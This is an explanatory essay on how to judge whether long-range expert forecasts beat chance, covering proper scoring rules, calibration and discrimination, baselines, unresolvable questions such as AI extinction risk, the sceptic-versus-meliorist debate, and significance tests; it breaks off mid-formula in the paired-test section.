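# Testing whether expert forecasts beat chance when outcomes come late or never

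## How forecasts are scored, and what counts as chance

Long-range forecasting means predicting what will happen ten or more years from now. In its stricter form, the forecaster gives a probability. Researchers have asked specialists how likely it is that a given country will acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, that machines will match human abilities by some date, or that humanity will die out before the century ends. Grant-makers use these probabilities to decide which dangers deserve money now, before the outcomes are known and usually without a record of how the same forecasters did on similar questions. Much of the literature is therefore about how to tell whether these forecasts contain more than luck.

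A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives a 10% probability to a global catastrophe by 2100. A question resolves when its outcome becomes known and someone can score the forecast. The horizon is the time between making the forecast and that date, here 74 years. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, the forecaster can correctly say that he gave that outcome 90%, and if one has, that events with a probability of 10% happen one time in ten.

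A quiet century can still shift the balance a little between two forecasters. Suppose one gave a catastrophe a 10% chance and a rival gave it 1%. The first gave a quiet century a 90% chance and the rival gave it 99%, so a quiet century would favour the rival by odds of only 1.1 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1. The same difficulty applies to the past. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues observe in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5%, and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. People can check a set of forecasts against a set of outcomes, but they need a score to do so.

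### Scores that reward honesty

The most common score comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that weather forecasters could not game. Under the schemes then in use, he complained, a forecaster often found it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather. For a yes/no question his score is

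Brier score = (q − x)²

where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% earns 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and a forecast of 50% earns 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice as large as those in use today.)

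The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Log score = ln(q) if the event happens, ln(1 − q) if it does not

On the log score, higher is better and 0 is perfect, though many papers flip the sign. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that fails to happen scores ln(0.2) = −1.61, and one who gave it 30% scores −0.36. The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who is certain and wrong scores negative infinity on the log score, and no later success can repair their average. To keep averages finite, Tetlock and colleagues changed every forecast of 0 to 1% and every forecast of 100% to 99% before taking logarithms. Both scores are widely used. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that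 the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that Metaculus, a similar site, uses the log score. Prophet Arena, which tests language models' forecasts, also uses the Brier score (*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 2025).

What the two have in common is that they are proper. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that he or she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Someone who believes p and reports q expects a score of

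p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p. The table shows this calculation for the forecaster who believes the probability is 10%. It also includes a rule that looks just as natural, the absolute difference between q and x.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected plain distance (lower is better) |
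|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | minus infinity | 0.10 |
| 10% (honest) | 0.09 | −0.33 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.13 | −0.44 | 0.34 |

Under plain distance, the forecaster does best by reporting zero. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) state that the best report under this rule is always 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to the true probability. A tournament that used it would reward people who believe a catastrophe has a 10% chance for reporting that it has none. The Brier score avoids this but gives little incentive for care when probabilities are small, because rounding 10% down to zero worsens the expected score by only 0.01.

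An improper scoring rule can rank forecasters wrongly even when data are plentiful. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products and several forecasters who predicted when each would fail. One forecaster used her information correctly. Another had the same information but predicted failures systematically too early. Two proper rules, one of them the log score, ranked the first forecaster ahead of the second. An improper "linear" score ranked the second ahead by a statistically significant margin, and more data would only have strengthened the apparent evidence for that wrong ranking.

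### Calibration and discrimination

An average score does not show why a forecaster did well or badly. Suppose that ten years ago a forecaster was asked, for each of ten countries, whether defence spending as a share of the government's budget would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next decade. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts questions of this form in an earlier project. To keep the sums short, this example uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to a rise.

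| Country | Rose in the decade before the forecast? | Forecast of a rise | Rose? | Squared gap per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | yes | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| C | yes | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| D, E | no | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| F, G, H, I, J | no | 10% | no | 0.01 |

The ten squared gaps add up to 1.70, so the Brier score is 0.17. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that any such score splits into three parts:

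Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Questions that received the same probability form a group, and each group's error is the squared gap between that probability and the share that came true. The calibration error is the average of these squared gaps, weighted by group size. Two of the five countries at 70% saw a rise (40%), and none of the five at 10% did, so the calibration error is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.05.

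Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. It is measured with the same groups, by comparing each group's frequency with the overall frequency, here 2 in 10. That gives 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2)² + 0.5 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04. (Meteorologists call this term "resolution", which is unrelated to a question resolving, and use "discrimination" for a closely related measure that starts from the outcomes. In the example, that measure compares the average forecast for countries with a rise, 70%, with the average for the others, 32.5%.) The last part, base-rate uncertainty, is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. It depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it. The three parts combine to give the score, 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.17.

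Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* reaches the same numbers in a more intuitive way. It recalibrates the forecasts after the fact by replacing each probability with how often the event happened when that probability was given. In the example, 70% becomes 40% and 10% becomes 0, and the Brier score falls from 0.17 to 0.12. The 0.05 improvement is the calibration error. A forecaster who gave 20% to every country would have scored 0.16, and the 0.04 difference between that score and 0.12 is the discrimination.

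This forecaster had some ability to tell the countries apart, since he put both countries that saw a rise in his high group. But his probabilities for that group were too high, which hurt his score. The difference matters because statistical correction can always repair calibration but cannot improve discrimination, as Zhu and Ebert note in a guide to checking weather forecasts. A user who knew this forecaster's habits could lower his 70% to 40%. But learning those habits requires a record, and for ten-year forecasts that record can't begin until a decade after the first forecast.

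The split also needs several forecasts at each probability. If the forecaster had used ten different numbers, each group would hold one country, its "frequency" would be 0 or 1, and he would score perfectly on discrimination whatever numbers he chose. Researchers usually sort forecasts into bins to avoid this, although the three parts then no longer add up exactly. Even two groups of five are far too few to rule out luck, which researchers assess with significance tests.

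### What counts as chance

Is 0.17 better than chance? The usual way to answer is the skill score:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who equals the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. The literature offers several baselines, all simple rules that need no insight. The simplest is a coin flip, which gives everything a 50% chance. If a question has more than two answers, the baseline can split the probability evenly among them, one third each in the example. Muehlhauser describes how Tetlock used such odds to represent a "dart-throwing chimp". A base-rate rule gives every country a probability equal to how often such events happen. A "no change" rule assumes that everything stays as it is, and trend extrapolation assumes that current trends will continue.

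| Baseline | Probability of a rise | Baseline's Brier score | Forecaster's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% for every country | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| No change | 0% for every country | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Even split over three answers | 33% for every country | 0.178 | 0.04 |
| Base rate of the decade before | 30% for every country | 0.17 | 0 |
| Base rate of the forecast decade | 20% for every country | 0.16 | −0.06 |
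| Trend extrapolation | 100% for A, B and C, 0% for the rest | 0.10 | −0.70 |

The same ten forecasts and outcomes make the forecaster comfortably better than chance, exactly as good as chance or much worse, depending on the row. Someone could cite the first row to praise the forecaster, or the last to criticize them, without making an arithmetical mistake.

Every baseline in the table except the trend gives the same probability to all ten countries. Such a rule has no discrimination, so its score is 0.16 plus the squared distance between that probability and 20%. On questions where change is rare, a forecaster can beat a coin flip just by knowing that change is rare. "Random guessing" can mean either splitting the probability evenly across the answers or picking one answer at random and giving it full certainty. In the example, the second method would score 0.40 on average, far worse than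 the even split. Researchers who report beating random guessing should specify which of the two they used.

The base rate is a harder test, and it can be defined in two ways. One is the past frequency, which a forecaster could have looked up. The other is the frequency in the period the forecasts cover, which nobody knew at the time. Tetlock and colleagues used the second kind, alongside "no change" and the 50% rule, and acknowledged that it gives the baseline an unfair advantage. The distinction goes back to Brier, who scored ten actual rain forecasts at 0.19 on his doubled scale. Always forecasting the frequency of rain that occurred in those ten cases would have scored 0.42, and always forecasting a typical long-run frequency of 20% would have scored 0.44, so his forecaster easily beat both. The forecaster in the example ties with the first kind of base rate and loses to the second.

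Siegert argues that the baseline should be whatever people would use if they had no forecast, and that the long-run average is often a poor choice when the quantity has a trend or tends to stay near its last value. In his example of forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, replacing the long-run average with a rule based on the previous summer cut the forecasts' measured discrimination nearly in half, from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees (on a relative of the Brier score for quantities), though the forecasts had not changed. By the same argument, "no change" or the trend is a better baseline than a coin flip in slow-moving fields such as demography or military spending. The effect of the baseline on the score is also a reason to fix it before the outcomes are known, since a researcher who chooses among six candidates afterwards can nearly always find one that the experts beat.

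The choice of scoring rule can also change the result when scores are close. The constant 20% forecast beat the forecaster on the Brier score, but he beats it on the log score, averaging −0.485 to its −0.500. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules guarantee first place only to a forecaster with the true probabilities. Different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. The log score also gives both "no change" and the trend rule an average of minus infinity, because each was certain and wrong at least once. If we soften their certainties to 99% and 1%, the trend rule averages −0.470, just ahead of the forecaster.

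The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill. The skill score corrects for this by dividing by the baseline's score. But the group adds that the skill score is unstable in small samples and not strictly proper, so it is better suited to reporting results than to setting incentives.

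Many past forecasts have no usable baseline. Muehlhauser surveyed old long-range forecasting exercises for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, and in most cases he could not reconstruct how hard the questions had been when people asked them. A poll of educated non-specialists, or a straight line through the earlier data, would have been enough of a baseline if someone had recorded it at the time.

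### Forecasts that escape scoring

Everything so far assumes that outcomes exist and that someone can compare them with the forecasts. For long-range questions, these assumptions can fail in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

Some forecasts can be fully scored only after a long wait. In 1997 Tetlock asked experts for the probability of nuclear war within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The first two dates have passed, but the others fall in 2047 and 2097. It may be possible to score part of such a forecast sooner. Taggart and colleagues consider forecasts of when an event will happen, scored before it has occurred. They show that proper scores still exist for the part of the forecast that lies before a fixed cut-off date. For example, someone who gives an invention a 20% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2045 can receive a fair score on the first claim in 2030, though that score doesn't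 test the second. The method also works for a forecast's median date, but not for its average date, because an average depends on the unseen years after the cut-off.

Other outcomes never come, or leave nobody to record them. "Machines will one day surpass people at every task" has no deadline, so events can confirm it but never refute it. A forecast of a treaty's effects cannot be scored if governments never sign it. Human extinction is the extreme case because it would leave nobody to score the forecast, and the scoring rules themselves then fail. The Brier score is proper because a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance does best on average by reporting 10%; a report of zero would score worse in the one case in ten where the event happens. If nobody can be scored in that case, the only possible score for a reported probability q is q². Lower scores are better, so the best report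 is zero whatever the forecaster believes. The log score fails in the same way. Waiting does not help with such questions, and some researchers instead use scores that compare forecasters with one another. Lost data causes a milder version of the problem. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. A later study found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

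The last group consists of predictions too vague to score. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be marked right or wrong. A 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is harder to mark, because it didn't specify how accurate "reliable" was. Another from 1964 promised a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Judges who know how the internet grew can still disagree about the decade in which this came true, depending on whether they take "wide" to mean thousands, millions or billions of users. Most of the old forecasts that Muehlhauser examined also came without probabilities, or with words such as "likely". Without probabilities, judges can't tell whether a forecaster who was right 50% of the time was well calibrated, having been 50% sure each time, or overconfident, having been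 90% sure. These problems have to be fixed when the question is written.

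## Four positions on whether long-range forecasters can be judged

Even with a clear question and a proper score, a reader in 2026 may not know whose forecasts about 2100 to believe. Researchers disagree about how much we can learn from a forecaster's past scores about their forecasts of events decades away. Sceptics think we can learn nothing from them on the questions that matter most. Meliorists think that some subjects are predictable far ahead and that only scoring will show which ones. Some researchers would score forecasters against one another instead of waiting for outcomes. Others defend stating probabilities even when nobody can show that the forecasters have any skill. These views overlap. Tetlock, for example, has worked both on scoring old long-range forecasts and on ways to evaluate forecasts without outcomes.

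### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a detailed version of this position in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments setting policy using estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, but not to such forecasts as academic work or as a help to private decision-makers.

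They ask readers to imagine that the two of them gave an 80% probability to aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take this seriously without evidence, because a probability is only as credible as the method that produced it. They then look for a method that could convince a doubter about AI.

One method is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident record of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. There is never a single correct class, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can accept. The choice matters more in politics. Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, the classes people have proposed are the extinction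 of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it, which is the source of most of the uncertainty.

A forecaster without a reference class might still reason from a model. No one has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from their sizes to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. These estimates rest on much weaker assumptions and don't address loss of control.

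That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The superforecasters were chosen for their top accuracy in earlier tournaments, where most questions resolved within a year. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability to extinction by AI before 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. According to AI as Normal Technology, the reasons participants wrote down were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

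A good record could in principle justify trusting a forecaster who cannot explain a judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that records have proved invaluable in geopolitics. But they return to the example of an alien landing. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, the record should not change anyone's mind, because an alien landing is too unlike an election for the skill to carry over. Without a reference class, the forecaster has no similar cases to reason from, and the evaluator has none on which to test the forecaster.

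They identify two further barriers. Extinction is a tail risk, an event that is very unlikely but would have very large consequences. By their calculation, it could take a hundred million scored forecasts to expose a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%. The outcome is also too far off for anyone to wait for it.

Tetlock and colleagues describe a broader doctrine about world politics in general, which they call Radical Skepticism. Radical Skeptics hold that tiny changes can alter the course of a complex society, and that nobody can measure those changes well enough to predict their effects or know in advance whether other forces will cancel or magnify them. They therefore think luck is the simplest explanation of apparent skill at long range. Tetlock's team present this position as an ideal type, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not fit it. They consider it worthwhile to forecast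 AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, and they accept that a good record on milestones is evidence of future accuracy. A successful 25-year forecast about nuclear weapons would count against Radical Skepticism but not against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about AI.

They extended the argument in a September 2025 guide to their views, in which AI as Normal Technology warned policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction" and said the field lacks ways to resolve its predictions. The guide added that people might be unable to agree that artificial general intelligence had arrived even after the event. In 2026 AI as Normal Technology still listed the 2024 essay among its foundational texts.

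### Replies to the reference-class argument

The most direct reply is that other risks have the same problem. AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, makes this reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its example is nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a more ordinary kind of risk. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. A forecaster could start from a base rate of one nuclear conflict in about 80 years, but every sensible forecaster adjusts it by judgement, because the base rate would stay the same even if a president announced on television that he was starting a nuclear war.

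The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is the harder case but calls the difference one of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor had also described reference classes as a matter of degree in 2024. Both sides accept a spectrum of questions from coin tosses to extinction. They disagree about how quickly a forecaster's track record loses value as questions move toward the extinction end, which neither essay measures.

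The alien example is also more extreme than the dispute it is meant to illustrate. Someone who thinks a landing has a one-in-a-million chance would need evidence favouring it by about a million to one to reach even odds, and no election record could provide that. The median expert and the median superforecaster differ over AI by only a factor of eight, so fairly weak evidence about which group judges such matters better would help a reader choose between them. The example shows that a record in one field cannot support an astonishing claim in another, but the sceptics need to show more than that. They can still answer that even weak evidence requires some link between the two kinds of question, and that nobody has shown one.

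In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor tried to distinguish speculative risks from other risks more sharply. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a risk speculative if further research could show that the true risk is zero. Early that year, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% probability of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and better measurements settled the matter. They argue that nuclear war is different because the uncertainty lies in how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it. They class catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend) as speculative, like the asteroid risk.

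The AI Futures Project objects that an all-knowing observer would give both a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe a probability of either 0% or 100%. The asteroid is another difficulty, because it was a speculative risk by this definition, yet its 2% estimate was respectable. Astronomers had measurements and a way to turn them into a probability. So being speculative can't be what makes the AI estimates unreliable, and the argument against them has to rest only on the lack of a model and of a relevant record.

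One case bears directly on whether a forecaster's record transfers from one kind of question to another. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a description of what 2026 would look like. The guide in AI as Normal Technology calls his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but says his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has conceded. An extinction forecast requires predicting both what machines will be able to do and how people will respond, so a record of forecasting AI capabilities would bear only on the first. But this is one forecaster, chosen after the fact by people who disagree with him.

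The AI Futures Project also appeals to COVID-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a camp of "growthers", who extrapolated the virus's spread, and a camp of "base-raters", who trusted that the world seldom changes much. The growthers were right, and the Project concludes that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if a danger were absent. That is reasonable advice on how to act, but the example is weak evidence about forecasters because it is one justified alarm and doesn't account for the unjustified ones. The essay itself mentions one of those, the Halley's Comet scare of 1910.

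### The argument from public justification

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is about governments rather than accuracy. It starts from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts something because of a probability must therefore be able to explain the number to the people affected, and it depends on the forecaster for that explanation. An official who bans the open release of AI models owes an explanation that someone offering odds on a horse race does not, because the ban takes something from the people and companies that would have used the models. If nobody can give a grounded explanation of an extinction estimate, the estimate cannot justify the ban.

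As evidence that this matters in practice, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests. In the authors' experience, many of the scholars objected because the government seemed to exceed its authority by acting on grounds that convinced only people who already shared the bill's premises. The authors offer no survey to support this impression.

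In reply, the AI Futures Project questions whether Narayanan and Kapoor meet their own standard. They want governments to act on discrimination by AI and the erosion of social trust, but there is no precise model of those risks either, and beliefs about them are also controversial. This objection applies to policies on these risks that restrict someone's freedom, but not to policies such as more research funding, which their original argument never ruled out.

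A further difficulty is that the 2024 essay itself contends that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, made without a number or a track record. AI as Normal Technology deliberately lists reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk and sets aside reasons why they might understate it, on the grounds that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. A burden of proof determines what a government should do when the evidence is poor, but it doesn't make the low estimates more accurate than the high ones. The two tests can also give different results in the other direction, since a forecaster with a superb record who refused to explain anything would pass a test of skill but might fail this one.

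### The meliorists' case

Tetlock and colleagues compare the long-range forecaster to a structural engineer, who cannot predict the day a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. Meliorists expect forecasters to be able to make similar estimates for slow-moving political variables with known causes. They argue that societies are less sensitive to small disturbances than the Radical Skeptics suppose, because some forces push events back towards a stable course. This creates pockets of predictability, and how long they last depends on the period, the subject and the forecaster.

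On this view, the way to find the pockets of predictability is to ask many questions of middling difficulty and score the answers. Nobody could predict who would be the American president in 25 years, and it took no insight in the 1990s to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. On questions between these extremes, nuclear specialists beat well-educated generalists at forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but specialists on borders did not beat generalists at forecasting border changes.

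Tetlock's team add that anyone who gives no weight to a good record must be certain that some abrupt change has destroyed its value. This is a fair point against sceptics who give the record zero weight, but it doesn't apply to those who would give it a very small weight.

The team also admit that either side can explain away almost any result. A sceptic can call a success an outlier, and a meliorist can blame a failure on untrained forecasters or an immature science. They therefore want both sides to bet, before the data arrive, on how large the experts' lead over non-experts will be, measured in standard deviations. In their illustration, a Radical Skeptic expects a lead of 0 on forecasts beyond five years (standard deviation 0.1), and a meliorist expects 0.2 (standard deviation 0.15).

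If we treat these bets as bell curves and ignore measurement error, a lead of 0.4, which the nuclear specialists achieved, would favour the meliorist by about 800 to 1. A lead of zero would favour the sceptic by less than 4 to 1, because the meliorist's wide curve also allows for failure. It would take about five independent results of zero to cancel one of 0.4. The sceptic therefore risks far more than the meliorist, so the two sides need to negotiate the widths of the curves as much as their centres. The nuclear result cannot decide the wager, because it came before the bets and the researchers had chosen subjects that gave forecasters a chance. For a new study, the researchers suggest that each side nominate hard but fair questions for the other.

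### Working without outcomes

Meliorists can't check forecasts about 2100 against outcomes until 2100. Ezra Karger, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock are among the researchers who would use intersubjective scores, which compare forecasts with one another. Under their method, reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn rewards for predicting one another's answers. The researchers hope that forecasters who expect others to look hard for the truth will do best by looking for it too. AI as Normal Technology grants that the method did as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasts of the effects of COVID-19 policies. But it doubts that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth about extinction, because there is so little evidence to find.

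Others defend long-range probabilities without claiming that any score has validated them. They argue that policymakers already rely on beliefs about the future, usually expressed in words such as "negligible" or "serious" that readers interpret differently. Even committed sceptics make long-range forecasts. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement by writers of both works, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI.

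Numbers make such beliefs easier to compare and to follow over time. In the same statement, three *AI 2027* authors give 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best humans. Their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario in April 2025. Readers can see how much later each date moved within the year. The 50-year expectation came without a probability, so a change of mind about it would be harder to notice.

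Forecasters can also find where they disagree by breaking their probabilities into parts. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both gave North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One thought the regime had only a 20% chance of surviving, but a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving, but only a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it did. They agreed on 18% despite holding opposite views of the country, and each could have corrected the other.

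Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters communicate so well with numbers in practice. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Later forecasters may also anchor on a published median and adjust only slightly, and the narrowing range would then look like growing knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about cost-benefit analysis, in which even a 1% chance of billions of deaths can justify drastic measures. A defender can reply that a probability may summarize somebody's opinion without measuring the risk. This reply fails once a grant-maker uses the numbers to rank dangers, because the quality of the ranking depends on the forecasters' skill.

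### The questions of fact

Much of the dispute turns on questions that evidence could answer, at least in part.

| Question | What sceptics expect | What their critics hope to show |
|---|---|---|
| How many resolved forecasts does it take to tell skill from luck? | More than anyone will collect on the subjects that matter | A number within reach of large tournaments |
| Does skill last? | An early lead fades like any lucky streak | Those who lead at 5 years still lead at 25 |
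| Does accuracy over short horizons carry over to long ones? | Too little to choose between experts | Enough to give some forecasters more weight |
| Can a record check very small probabilities? | No, because habitual exaggeration stays invisible | Partly, with finer probability scales and scores that punish missed disasters |
| Do substitute scores track the truth? | They reward agreement, which may be shared error | They favour the same forecasts as outcomes do, where both exist |

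Someone who values probabilities only as a record of opinion can accept the sceptics' answer in every row. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the second row, most of their argument still holds, because they never denied that political forecasters can have lasting skill.

The third row has a problem that more data on forecasters' skill would not fix. Short-range scores can separate two forecasters only if they disagree about something that resolves soon. Asterisk reports that authors from both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term at a two-day workshop in July 2025 and were surprised to find none, although they disagreed "wildly" about the long run. They have since been working on measures that might show earlier which future is coming. Until such measures exist, both camps could forecast the next few years equally well, and even complete records of their scores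 would give a judge no reason to prefer either view of 2050.

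## How many resolved questions it takes to tell skill from luck

Sceptics and meliorists can address part of their dispute before more forecasts come due. The number of resolved questions needed to tell skill from luck depends on how large the skill is, how widely the scores vary and how independent the questions are of one another. Given values for these three, a researcher can calculate the number in advance.

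The usual tool is a significance test. It starts from a null hypothesis, which states precisely what "only luck" would mean. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as striking as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. The table shows four tests of the forecaster from the earlier example, who gave five countries a 70% chance of a rise in defence spending and five others a 10% chance. Spending rose in two of the first five and in none of the others.

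| Test | Null hypothesis | Result for this forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Spiegelhalter's Z | Every event's true probability is the one he stated | Z = 0.30, p = 0.77 |
| Permutation test | His forecasts are unrelated to which events happen | p = 0.22 |
| Paired test against a coin flip | His average score is no better than the baseline's | t = 1.13, p = 0.14 |
| Bootstrap against a coin flip | The two average scores are equal | 95% interval for his advantage: −0.06 to 0.20 |

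None of the four tests rejects its null hypothesis. A rejection on Spiegelhalter's test would have shown that he was miscalibrated. On the others, a rejection would have counted in his favour if he had outscored the alternative.

### Testing one forecaster's record

To allow for how hard the questions are, Spiegelhalter (1986), in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, compared a forecaster's Brier score with the score that the forecaster's own probabilities imply. If an event really has probability q, the expected squared gap is q(1 − q). Subtracting this from the actual squared gap leaves (x − q)(1 − 2q), which averages zero for a calibrated forecaster. The test adds up these differences and divides by their standard deviation:

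Z = Σ(x − q)(1 − 2q) ÷ √[Σ(1 − 2q)²q(1 − q)]

With many independent questions, Z follows the standard bell curve if the forecaster is calibrated, so a value beyond ±1.96 rejects calibration at the 5% level. *Spiegelhalter's Z-test*, from the software package calzone, describes a simulation in which the test wrongly rejected calibrated forecasts 4.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

The ten-country forecaster's probabilities imply an expected total squared gap of 5 × 0.21 + 5 × 0.09 = 1.50, and his actual total was 1.70. The standard deviation is √(5 × 0.0336 + 5 × 0.0576) = 0.68, so Z = 0.20 ÷ 0.68 = 0.30. Z is small even though he overestimated the chance of a rise in both groups, because the two errors largely cancelled. His squared gaps totalled 0.60 more than expected in the 70% group but 0.40 less in the 10% group, where there were no rises, the best possible result for a low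 forecast.

*brier*, a manual page for the statistical software Stata, gives a similar example, in which a local pundit gave teams an average chance of 48% in 20 basketball games and 65% of them won. Z was only −0.63, but a simpler test comparing the 13 wins with the 9.6 implied by the pundit's probabilities gives a z-value of about 1.7. The factor 1 − 2q also means that a forecast of exactly 50% adds nothing to Z, however often such events happen. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that Z reacted less strongly to deliberately spoiled forecasts than a rival test that sorts forecasts into bins. This suggests that Z has less power, meaning a smaller chance of detecting a real fault.

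Passing Spiegelhalter's test is not evidence that a forecaster beats a baseline. In *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, a prediction market forecast whether 18 economics experiments would succeed when repeated. It passed the test (p = 0.15), but its Brier score was 2% worse than if it had always forecast the actual success rate. One statistical model failed the test on 31 philosophy experiments (p = 0.04), even though it scored 10% better than the same kind of baseline.

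The permutation test instead tests for discrimination. It works like writing the forecaster's ten probabilities on cards, shuffling them and dealing one to each country. In two deals out of nine, both countries where spending rose would get a 70% card, and the Brier score would be 0.17, the same as the forecaster's actual score. In the other deals it would be 0.29 or 0.41. The p-value is therefore 2/9, or 0.22. With only two rises, a forecaster who splits ten countries into two equal groups cannot get the p-value down to 0.05, even by putting both rises in the right group. If he had singled out only those two countries, the p-value would have been 1/45, or 0.02. For longer records, a computer deals the cards thousands of times and counts how often a shuffled score matches or beats the real one.

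Shuffling leaves the set of probabilities unchanged, so the test does not measure calibration. Halving all ten of his forecasts would not change the p-value. When a study mixes horizons, the researcher should shuffle only among questions with the same horizon. Otherwise a forecaster could pass just by knowing that more can happen in 25 years than in five.

For a grant-maker, beating a baseline usually matters more than either of these properties. The paired test takes the baseline's squared gap on each question and subtracts the forecaster's. It then divides the average difference by its standard error:

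t = average difference ÷ (s ÷ √n)

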